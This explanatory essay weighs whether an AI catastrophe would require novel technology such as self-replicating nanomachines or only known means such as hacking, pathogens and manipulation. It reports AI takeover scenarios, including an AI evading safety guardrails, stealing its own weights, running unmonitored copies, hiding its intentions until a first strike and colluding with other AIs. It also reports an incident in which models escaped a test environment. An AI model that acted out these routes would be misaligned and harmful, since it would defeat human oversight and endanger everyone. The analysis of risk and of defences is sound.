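# Does an AI catastrophe require new methods of harm, or are known ones enough?

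## What the question is and what counts as new

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe come in two versions. In one, a machine far more capable than its makers invents a new weapon, such as microscopic robots that copy themselves, and people have no defence because they did not know the threat existed. In the other, an AI system, or a person using one, relies on what already exists, such as hackers' tools, money, hired helpers and known diseases. If a catastrophe requires an invention, the danger depends largely on how hard the invention is and whether AI can make it. If known methods are enough, the danger depends largely on how well present defences would hold against an attacker with more skill or labour than any before.

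The subject reached a wide public on September 8, 2026, when the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, saying that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Klare (2026), in *How AI Could Kill Us All*, describes the alarm of those weeks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the day after Coxon resigned, is typical of how reporters explained the danger. People might turn a very powerful AI into a weapon, or they might lose control of it. In both cases, the harm comes by familiar means: biological and chemical weapons, a cyberattack on infrastructure, or the concentration of power. The least familiar item is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build stronger versions of itself. This would make the attacker more capable but would not hurt anyone directly.

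Other outlets produced much the same list. Lee (2026), in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, named bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, disinformation and advanced weaponry. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News, lists nuclear war, disease and the old thought experiment of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. Only the paper clip scenario plainly requires technology nobody has. But the disease is an "unstoppable" one of the AI's own design. Since disease is a familiar kind of harm but this particular disease does not exist, whether it counts as a new method depends on what "new" means.

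### Four senses of "new"

In the plainest sense, a new method of harm is one that relies on a new technology. The usual example is molecular nanotechnology, which would use tiny machines to build things atom by atom, including more of the machines. No one has built such machines, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could.

A new discovery can also fall within a known kind of weapon. In 2022 researchers had an AI system meant for designing medicines propose poisons instead. It generated thousands of candidate chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known one, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Armies have had chemical weapons for more than a century, so only the molecules were new. Turning one of these candidates into a weapon would also take further work.

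Sometimes the method is old and only its user or scale is new. Klare recounts an incident that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. People have hacked into computers for decades, and what was new was that AI models did it.

Finally, a plan can be new even when its parts are known. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes one in which an AI takes over a country, builds up a robotic infrastructure there, and then releases biological weapons. People have staged coups, built robots and made biological weapons, but never as steps in one plan. A plan that seems to use only known parts can still depend on a new technology. This one needs robots that could keep an industrial economy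 running without people, and those do not exist.

The dispute is about whether an AI catastrophe would require new technologies or discoveries. A mechanism of harm is novel if it depends on a technology or discovery that does not yet exist. It is known if people have already used it, built it or described it in working detail, and it remains known when an AI uses it, runs it in many places at once or makes it part of its own plan. Hardly anyone denies that AI would bring new users and new scale, but counting those as novelty would make every AI catastrophe novel by definition.

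The line between new and known methods is hardest to draw in biology. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (September 2025), Chin knew of no credible claims that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons, and so attributed AI's contribution to uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a task with an AI model than without it. A year later, one of the headlines Klare collected reported that an AI had created viruses not found in nature. That discovery is not by itself a route to a weapon, but it shows how quickly a statement about what AI has not yet found can go out of date.

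### Two levels of outcome, two sources of harm

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a severe pandemic or a great war, from which humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Chin roughly defines a catastrophe as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Keeping the two separate is better for judging whether new methods are needed, because a method that is more than enough to cause a catastrophe may fall far short of causing an existential one.

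Public debate often conflates extinction with other catastrophes. Axios notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control to others, so the probabilities people quote may refer to different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, a senior member of Anthropic's staff, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Toby Walsh in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of "a catastrophic outcome" at 10% to 25%.

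A team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, took the strictest reading of the question. They asked only whether an AI could wipe out humanity, and left aside whether it would try. One member explained in Scientific American that they did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as enough.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the upper level more finely. They distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse, in which some people may survive but nobody can restore a viable civilisation, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may be alive and even prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of regaining it. Each outcome needs its own evidence. Extinction is especially hard to argue for because people live across the planet in very different circumstances,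 and anyone who makes that case has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. Disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, since people could hand over one decision after another until they were no longer able to take them back.

A worse outcome does not necessarily need a newer method. A known pathogen might be enough for a catastrophe but not for extinction, in which case extinction by disease would need something novel. Permanent disempowerment, however, is just as existential as extinction, and it might happen without any weapon.

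It also matters whether the harm comes from misuse or from a misaligned AI. Misuse is people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a takeover would occur if one such system, or many acting together, gained power that humans could not take back. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* observes that the two cases rest on different assumptions about what the AI can do. In misuse, people supply the motive and do the physical work, so the AI only has to help. A misaligned AI has to find people or machines to do that work. If it intends to outlast the people who run the power stations, it also needs something to replace them, which may require new technology even if killing them would not.

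*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is a response to people who ask "But how?" when they hear talk of extinction. It describes futures in which all or nearly all humans are killed, and sorts them by who, if anyone, intends the killing: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. In the story without intent, robots come to dominate the economy and politics until solar panels and machine infrastructure take over farmland and people starve. In the story about states, automated drone fleets respond to each border violation with a deeper one until the war is global. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments uses publicly available information to make pathogens.

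Starvation, war and disease are among the oldest causes of death, but all three stories also assume robots doing work that people do today, on a scale that does not exist. The starvation story would not work without the robots. The company with the pathogens could perhaps have used human staff instead, though secrecy would have been harder. Whether a route to catastrophe requires new methods therefore depends on whether it would still work without its unfamiliar parts, and not only on whether the cause of death is familiar.

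### What would settle the question

A novel mechanism is necessary for an outcome only if no known mechanism, alone or combined with others, could cause it. A claim of necessity is easy to refute, because one known mechanism or combination that could cause the outcome is enough. It is hard to prove, because every known mechanism and combination has to be ruled out. If somebody showed that cyberattacks alone could not kill a hundred million people, they would still have to examine pathogens, nuclear war and ordinary politics, as well as cyberattacks combined with any of these.

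A route is "adequate" only if it reaches all the way to the outcome in question. Sienicki and Sienicki lay out a typical chain for an existential catastrophe that starts with a disaster: a hazardous use or behaviour of AI has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, the damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and then preservation or recovery fails too. Each link needs a separate argument. Proof that AI systems can break into computers supports an early link but not the later ones. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that, although blocking an essential link lowers the risk from that pathway, conclusions about the total risk must take into account alternative routes and weaknesses that several routes share.

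Necessity, sufficiency and likelihood are also separate questions. A novel weapon would not be sufficient for a catastrophe, because someone or something would have to build it, deliver it and have a reason to use it, and defences would have to fail. An adequate known route, if there is one, may still be improbable, and could even be less probable than a route that depends on an invention. But it would remove one reason for reassurance, the belief that nothing terrible can happen until AI makes a breakthrough in weaponry.

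### The appeal for takeover routes

Much of this argument goes back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about superhuman AI long before the subject was widely taken seriously. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky told a well-known story in which an AI develops nanotechnology using biological materials ordered by mail, which put off some readers who otherwise agreed with him. One of them, who had worked in materials science, wrote a forum post in about 2013 under a title beginning *For FAI* ("FAI" stands for friendly AI). The writer thought self-replicating nanomachines were less likely than superhuman AI, so including them made the story less probable, though they were meant to make it more convincing. The writer also thought they were unnecessary, because a smarter-than-human AI could take control by "time tested methods" such as manipulating people,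 rigging elections and killing its enemies. Holden Karnofsky later developed this argument at length.

A reader replied that nanotechnology had only ever been an example. The reader argued that the AI would either invent a powerful technology or use an existing one in a new and highly effective way, and that with a dozen such options, at least one would probably work. This is a disjunctive argument, which holds that an outcome is likely because any one of several routes would bring it about. The reader also groups new technology with new uses of old technology, which need to be kept separate when asking whether a catastrophe requires new methods.

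In April 2014, Katja Grace's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* asked readers of the forum LessWrong, on MIRI's behalf, for other routes to takeover. Each suggestion had to describe how an AI could get from an internet-connected computer to control of substantial physical resources, using technology that normal scientists would expect within 15 years. Grace added that "limited involvement of advanced nanotechnology and quantum computers would be appreciated." She wanted concrete scenarios because they would help people prepare and would probably persuade them more than abstract arguments do. In *Project guide*, a plan for researchers who might take the work further, Grace and Muehlhauser added that specific scenarios would make it clearer whether prevention was feasible. They also told researchers to check that no suggestion was dangerous to publish.

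Most of the answers under *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* relied on ordinary means. The AI might run a very successful legal business, spread through computers using published software flaws, blackmail governments with pathogens, or give advice so good that whoever ignored it fell behind. Some readers disliked the exercise. One called it a request for scary stories, since nobody had stated what the AI could do or what technology it would have. Another wrote a parody set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone. The parody makes a fair point, since a storyteller can credit an AI with things that the next generation of ordinary products will do anyway.

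The most careful reply came from an anonymous reader who tried to define what should be off limits. The reader proposed allowing the AI any skill that any human has ever had, without mistakes or fatigue and in as many copies as its computers allow, but nothing beyond that. It could do the work of ten thousand genius physicists, but not that of a super-physicist who discovers new laws of nature. This limit is very nearly the line between known and novel mechanisms, and the reader found it hard to stick to. Exploiting software bugs everywhere at once seemed to the reader too much like magic, although hackers exploit bugs every day. Each step of a plan to recruit a secret following over the internet passed the test, since plenty of people know how to do it, but the plan as a whole struck the reader as a repeat of the nanotechnology story.

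## Predicting the outcome without naming the method

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think their main conclusion does not depend on the details of a takeover story, whereas the anonymous reader who tried to set limits on such stories assumed that the details mattered. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. They define a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They are confident that it would win a conflict with humanity, though they do not claim to know how.

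*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separates hard calls about the future from easy ones. Nobody can say which lottery numbers will come up tomorrow, but anyone who buys a ticket can be fairly sure of losing. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, counts this among the book's best passages. When a technology will arrive is usually a hard call, but the book says, in a sentence Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Book Review*, that what happens to everyone if superintelligence arrives soon "can, with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning, be an easy call". In AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the easy call is that people lose control of superhuman AI by default. Someone could find that easy to predict and still find it hard to predict whether everyone would die.

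### The chess comparison

The book's example of an easy prediction is the result of a chess game between a person and Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Predicting Stockfish's moves would require playing at least as well as it does, but anyone who knows how much stronger it is can predict that it will win. An online supplement to the book, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, applies the same reasoning beyond chess. It argues that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

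Yudkowsky made this argument in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He asked what a weak chess player can mean by calling Garry Kasparov better than some lesser grandmaster, when the weak player would guess the same next move for both. He answered that the weak player is predicting that Kasparov is more likely to win, and a run of losses by Kasparov would show the belief to be false. His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns, provided he knows that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to do it and knows the city.

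Those conditions are a good test of the prediction about AI. The rules of chess supply the goal, but what an AI would want is disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that training will leave it with aims that conflict with human survival. The easy call is about the other conditions, namely whether an AI that wanted to defeat humanity would have enough skill and knowledge of the world to do so.

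Stockfish beats people with pieces and rules they already know, so the chess comparison does not imply that an AI would need new methods. For victory by new means, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, in a passage from their book quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). The cavalry would lose to weapons that nobody had in 1825. A person can accept the lesson from chess and still doubt that an AI could invent the equivalent of those weapons.

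### Where chess and the world differ

The Elo rating system forecasts chess results from players' past games. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates their own rating at about 1100, against 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. That gives titotal about one chance in 24,000 of beating Carlsen, though titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large. The chess engine Stockfish 14 is rated about 3549, so Carlsen could expect about 2% of the points against it.

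By the same formula, the outcome is harder to predict when the gap is small. A player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score only 57%. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI that is ahead by a very wide margin, smarter than humanity collectively, while their critics are often thinking of the first AI that is somewhat better than people. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so there is no measured gap to put into the formula.

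When no past events can test a forecast, people may look at the forecaster's track record. Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's older writing in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. His impression was that some dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that the track record was worse than expected. This is a reason not to take Yudkowsky's forecast on trust, though it does not show that his argument for it is wrong. Not all of his bold predictions were bad. Mowshowitz recalls that many people thought Yudkowsky was crazy for saying that a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape. The AI company DeepMind then solved much more of the problem without a superintelligence.

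Chess players also see the whole board and know all the rules. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that this makes chess a poor model of a world where generals are regularly surprised by the enemy and scientists by their own experiments. More intelligence does not always prevent such surprises. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially.

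Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply the point to strategy. They expect superior intelligence to help most with work that can be judged on its own merits, such as a piece of software, and least with plans that unfold over years among many unpredictable people. Their evidence includes cognitive tests from the Swedish army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors had scored 1.2 above. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. This is weak evidence about machines, since it compares people with other people and high pay may not reflect good strategy.

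An outcome can be easy to predict even if the events leading to it are not. The friend driving to the airport can't foresee the traffic, but can still get there by watching the road and changing course. Similarly, an AI that adapted faster than its opponents might win a chaotic conflict without a long plan. But it would have to learn by acting, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

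The two sides in chess start with equal forces, whereas Understanding AI points out that a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that a casual player could beat a superintelligence that had only its king and pawns. Games with smaller handicaps give a more mixed picture. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of titotal's essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one experienced amateur reports beating Stockfish 16 at the first attempt when it started without a rook, but losing badly to Leela Queen Odds, an engine that starts without its queen. Another commenter explains that Stockfish plays as if its opponent will reply perfectly, which is hopeless from a lost position, while Leela Queen Odds plays as if its opponent will make the mistakes that good human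 players make. Skill can therefore overcome a large disadvantage against fallible opponents, up to a limit that is unknown outside chess.

Finally, people can use AI themselves. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes all the world's grandmasters together choosing one move a day against AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and its author would bet heavily on AlphaZero. But these grandmasters have no engine, and a person who runs a copy of the program and plays its moves has roughly even chances, as Understanding AI observes. Barak and Edelman likewise think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term aims and people who have AI tools. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in Kraus' account, that nobody would know how to keep those other AIs on humanity's side, and that the AIs might collude with each other. That reply depends on how hard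 it is to control an AI's goals, which the chess comparison does not address.

### Existence proofs and forecasts

Although Yudkowsky and Soares say that the method is hard to predict, they spend three chapters on a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Their online notes, *Resources for Part II*, state that the story "isn't a prediction". They explain that each choice they made in writing it may seem plausible, but that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few such choices.

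A story like this can serve as an existence proof, showing that at least one route is open. In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls his standard nanotechnology scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a sufficiently capable AI could do at least this well and would probably find something better. An existence proof can be valid even if events are very unlikely to unfold as it describes. It fails only if some step is impossible or beyond the AI in question.

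A story can also serve as a forecast. In that case every step has to be likely, and an implausible step counts heavily against the forecast even if the step is possible.

Much of the disagreement comes from reading an example of what might happen as a prediction. *AI 2027* is a scenario that ends with an AI exterminating humanity by the mid-2030s. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, acknowledges that the scenario is meant to outline a possibility, but says that no one knows how likely it is. That is fair, but it does not show that the scenario could not happen. Mowshowitz complains of a cruder version of this response, in which a reader dismisses every danger because one detail of a story sounds silly.

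Defenders can make the opposite mistake of treating an existence proof as a prediction. An existence proof shows that a takeover could happen, while "everyone dies" is a claim about what would happen. To support that claim, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the premise that many paths lead to the same outcome. Their notes assert this premise, and the story supports it by having Sable try several tactics at once, so that it can still succeed if one fails. But a story cannot establish how many of the tactics would work in reality.

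A scenario meant as an existence proof proves nothing if one of its steps depends on a technology that nobody has shown to be possible. A known mechanism has already been shown to be possible, so the remaining questions are whether an AI could use it and whether it would do enough harm. Even people who expect a real superintelligence to invent things therefore have good reason to look for scenarios that don't require inventions.

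### Adding up the routes

The premise that many paths lead to the same outcome is called the disjunctive argument, and it can be strong even when each path is unlikely to work. Suppose five routes to takeover each have a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance that at least one works is about 23%.

This result depends on the routes being independent. If all five succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is only 5%, the same as for one route. The real chance is probably between these two figures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that defences are poor, that each route then has an independent 50% chance of working, and that every route fails otherwise. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 9.7%.

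The routes are probably linked. Mowshowitz, who thinks the book's conclusion is probably true, lists the hard steps in the Sable story. The copies of the AI have to work together, they have to get well ahead of other AI systems, and people must not discover what is happening in time to organise a response. If any of these steps failed, hacking, bribery and a pandemic would all become harder, so adding more routes would not help an AI get past the obstacles they share.

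The AI also has to make the attempt. Let q be the chance that a capable AI attempts a takeover, and p₁, p₂ and so on the chances that each route works if it does. With independent routes, the chance of a successful takeover is

P = q × (1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)).

The figures below are illustrations, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| Assumptions | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
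| q = 20%; four known routes and one novel route, each at 30% | 16.6% |
| The same, without the novel route | 15.2% |
| The same, with only the novel route | 6.0% |
| All five routes at 30%, but q = 10% | 8.3% |
| q = 20%, but all five routes at 15% | 11.1% |
| q = 20%; four known routes at 2% each, one novel route at 30% | 7.1% |
| The same, without the novel route | 1.6% |

On the first set of numbers, proving the novel route impossible would lower the risk by only 1.4 percentage points, so someone who accepts those numbers should not be very reassured to learn that nanotechnology will never work. Halving the chance of an attempt would lower the risk much more. It would also help more than halving the chance of success on every route, because an AI with several good options needs only one of them to work.

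In the last two rows, by contrast, the known routes work poorly, and ruling out the novel one would remove more than three quarters of the risk. The disjunctive argument therefore cannot show that a novel route is unnecessary. That depends on how well the known routes would work, which has to be established separately for each.

The formula also leaves out several things that could change the answer. For example, it allows the AI to try every route. If people would shut the AI down after one failed attempt, it has to choose a single route. With every route at 30%, the total then falls to 6%, whether or not a novel route is among the options.

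The value of q is not really separate from the other numbers either. An AI that expected to fail might wait, so better defences could reduce both the chance of an attempt and the chance that it succeeds. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that taking over the universe would help with almost any goal but is so difficult and resource-intensive that hardly anyone pursuing an ordinary goal considers it. It may be easier for an AI, but whether it is easy enough to be worthwhile is an empirical question.

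The formula does not cover misuse or a gradual, unplanned handover of decisions, because q refers only to an AI that attempts a takeover. A route with a 30% chance of ending human control may have a much smaller chance of killing everyone.

### The case for demanding a mechanism

Critics object that nobody can test a risk whose mechanism is unspecified. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that rests on a "daisy chain of thought experiments" instead of extraordinary evidence. An engineer who says that a bridge will fall can point to the part that will break, and others can inspect it. Nobody can check a prediction of AI catastrophe this way if it specifies neither the machine nor its plan.

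In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) takes the risk seriously but is equally dissatisfied with the evidence. Physicists accepted the counterintuitive idea that moving clocks run slow because they could not explain the facts without it. Nielsen sees no comparable evidence in the debate over AI, where people seldom change their minds about major questions and experts still disagree enormously. Axios, for example, reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

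Describing how a catastrophe would happen creates a different problem, because each uncertain step makes the whole story less likely. In Kraus' summary of the Sable story, the AI gets round its safety guardrails, steals the file of numbers that makes it work, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, makes itself much smarter and then invents a decisive technology. If each of these seven steps had an 80% chance of success given that the previous ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would have a 21% chance. Readers who find each step believable may not notice how much lower the combined probability is.

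Kraus also treats each obstacle in the story as a chance for people to intervene. Developers could take warning signs more seriously, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read a suspect system's messages and memory for signs of a plot. In the story, people do little of this. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus thought these assumptions were already unrealistic in 2025 and would be even less plausible once AI reached Sable's level.

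The most serious complaint is that people can use "it will think of something" to defend any conclusion. If a critic shows that one plan would fail, a pessimist can say that a superintelligence would choose another. An optimist can equally say that people with AI advisers will think of a defence. Nielsen warns pessimists against confusing "I do not know of a solution" with "there is no solution". In the 1970s and 1980s, many people thought that population growth would inevitably end in calamity, but cities, birth control and better farming largely averted this in ways that few had foreseen.

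Grace argues that the general argument proves too much, because it applies equally to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future from humans, yet most people regard the harm they do as a problem that society can contain. If AI is different because corporations consist of people, or because corporations are not intelligent or coherent enough, then anyone making the argument has to include those differences and show that they matter.

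Grace also doubts that intelligence by itself brings power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because of what other people have discovered and built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and in other fields people may soon find defences against a better attack.

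The term "superintelligence" also covers a wide range of capability. Grace writes that a group of AI systems slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while one as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. An argument that a superintelligent AI would win is therefore incomplete without an estimate of where the AI falls between these two levels.

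### The replies

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the complaint about multiplied steps by pointing out that the AI may have more than one way to complete a step. Suppose it has two independent ways to complete each of the seven steps, and each way has an 80% chance of working. The chance of completing a given step rises from 80% to 96%, and the chance of completing all seven rises from 21% to 75%. So it matters whether an objection applies to one tactic or to every tactic available at that step. Better laboratory security might stop one pandemic plot, while reliable monitoring of the AI's actions could stop many plots.

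Nielsen gives three reasons why it is hard to supply a convincing mechanism even if the danger is real. The most direct way to prove that a route to extinction exists is to describe it, but a detailed enough description would help someone follow it. A convincing argument would also lead people to act, which might prevent the event it predicted. And a pathway that people can describe in detail does not, by definition, require superhuman intelligence to find. These obstacles would exist whether or not the fear was well founded, so they can explain why a detailed mechanism is missing, but they are not a reason to think that one exists.

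Nielsen's last reason implies that any collection of takeover scenarios will over-represent known mechanisms, because people can best describe the routes closest to what they already know how to do. People would come up with few convincing novel routes whether none existed or they existed but were too hard to find, so the shortage is weak evidence about how likely such routes are.

The charge that the risk is untestable is true of the prediction as a whole, but less true of its parts. Researchers can measure whether AI systems break into computers or deceive the people who supervise them. Grace also describes what the world might look like if each of her objections were right, which observers can check. For example, if AI systems turned out not to pursue goals very much, she expected demand to be mainly for systems that turn an input into an output, such as a description into a picture. By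 the end of 2025, according to Kraus, businesses were trying to build agents that pursue goals on their own. That counts against this objection but leaves her others open.

Neither side has good grounds for great confidence. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are too certain, but adds that sceptics have not won the argument either, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. The lack of a specified mechanism is a good reason to reject a forecast of 99%, but it would justify a forecast near zero only if people could expect to foresee every workable route to catastrophe.

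Nielsen proposes a way to discuss unknown mechanisms without giving an AI godlike powers. The first step is to ask an imaginary all-knowing oracle whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap recipe that a bright teenager could follow to destroy the world. The answer depends on the laws of physics and on what people can build, not on AI. Unless the answer might be yes, there is no point in asking whether an AI could find the recipe, whether its safeguards would keep the recipe from people, and whether anyone would use it. Nielsen has found that people's intuitions about whether such recipes exist differ widely, and that quite a few scientists with a broad view of technology consider them plausible.

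## New technology as the route to catastrophe

The best-known candidate for a weapon that only a superhuman AI could invent is a microscopic machine that builds copies of itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the general outline of the story in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI improves itself until it is far more capable than people, prepares in secret to avoid being shut down by its programmers, and acts openly once it no longer needs to hide. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, Bostrom counts the AI's ability to plan or to make money as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. If the AI has no equals and people have not prepared effective safeguards, Bostrom thinks the result is predictable "without knowing anything about the detailed means".

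Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) describes one such means. The AI designs molecular parts, has ordinary companies make them, and pays or persuades someone who doesn't know the customer is an AI to put them together. The parts form a tiny factory, which builds the real machines. In an older version, in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the first factory is very primitive and several improved generations follow. The finished machines copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the world unnoticed, and kill everyone at the same moment.

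### What such machines would give an AI

Unlike other weapons, machines that copy themselves would not need a factory to produce more of them. Suppose one machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, roughly as much as a bacterium, and the number of machines doubles every day. Together they would weigh about a gram after 40 days, roughly as much as a paper clip, about a tonne after 60 days, and more than a million tonnes after 80 days.

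No real population doubles forever. The essay *grey goo is unlikely* notes that a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and that a machine made largely of something rare would have trouble finding more of it. Yudkowsky's machines consist of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which are plentiful, but algae consist mostly of the same elements and still run out of iron.

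The small size of the machines would also help an AI that needed to hide. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, MIRI expects a superintelligence to give nobody cause for concern until it is confident a first strike would succeed. Preparing a nuclear war or building an army of robots would involve many people and a lot of visible equipment. In Yudkowsky's story, the only outsiders involved are a few suppliers and one unwitting helper.

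The greatest advantage of new technology to an AI would be independence from people. Unlike any known weapon, self-copying machines that could also build other things would replace the people who keep an AI's power and computers running. This is why Yudkowsky presents nanotechnology as a way to gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

### Whether the machines are possible

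The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers" that would build almost anything by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, thought assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about this.

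Smalley had objected that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control each atom, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that no proposed assembler had such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecules that do much of the building in living cells, work without them, because atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours and do not need to be held.

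Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Biology has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Either the assembler was a kind of living thing, with the weaknesses of living things, or it depended on undiscovered chemistry.

Drexler chose the mechanical option, a nanofactory in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, much as machines bring parts together in an ordinary factory. Unwanted reactions would be rare because the wrong molecules would never come into contact. Smaller parts also move faster, and Drexler estimated that shrinking them by a factor of a million would let a factory produce a million times as much for its weight. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one, and that probably very few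 reactions could be controlled this way.

The New Atlantis, an American journal, concluded the following year that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. *grey goo is unlikely* reports a similar view, that Smalley had made up an unworkable design and argued against it, although the essay raises other objections to nanobots. Smalley's question about which reactions would work was still a good one, but the letters did not answer it, and only experiments could.

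Even if Drexler was right, he was defending a different machine from the one in Yudkowsky's story. He told Smalley that nanofactories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who later tried to develop the idea, describes a device that might sit on a desktop and would need electricity, cooling and a supply of gas such as propane. It would therefore depend on human industry. A machine that operates outdoors must also find its own materials, power itself and move around.

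The best reply to claims that self-replicating molecular machines are impossible is that living cells are such machines. Some bacteria live on little more than sunlight, air and water. It is still uncertain whether a designed version could be much better than life. The evidence that a design would work is stronger the closer it stays to biology, but a closer design would also add less to what biology can already do. For example, a slightly improved bacterium would be a new pathogen, but it could not run a power station.

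### The attempt to build with diamond

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, looked into how far the engineering had got. The title comes from Yudkowsky's name for the machines. "Diamondoid" usually refers to a family of molecules in which carbon atoms form strong cages, as in diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which began work in the early 2000s, chose such materials for their stiffness and planned to have working nanofactories on the market by 2030.

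The first task was to pick up a pair of carbon atoms with a tool, put them on a diamond surface and take the tool away. Friction doesn't hold single atoms the way it holds a brick in your hand, so the tool has to form a chemical bond with the atoms and then break it at the right moment. In one computer study, pulling the tool away tended to lift the carbon off again. The simulated attempts failed four times out of five with a germanium tool and every time with a silicon one. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked every time, which titotal thought unlikely. The study also found that two loaded tools would stick together if they touched.

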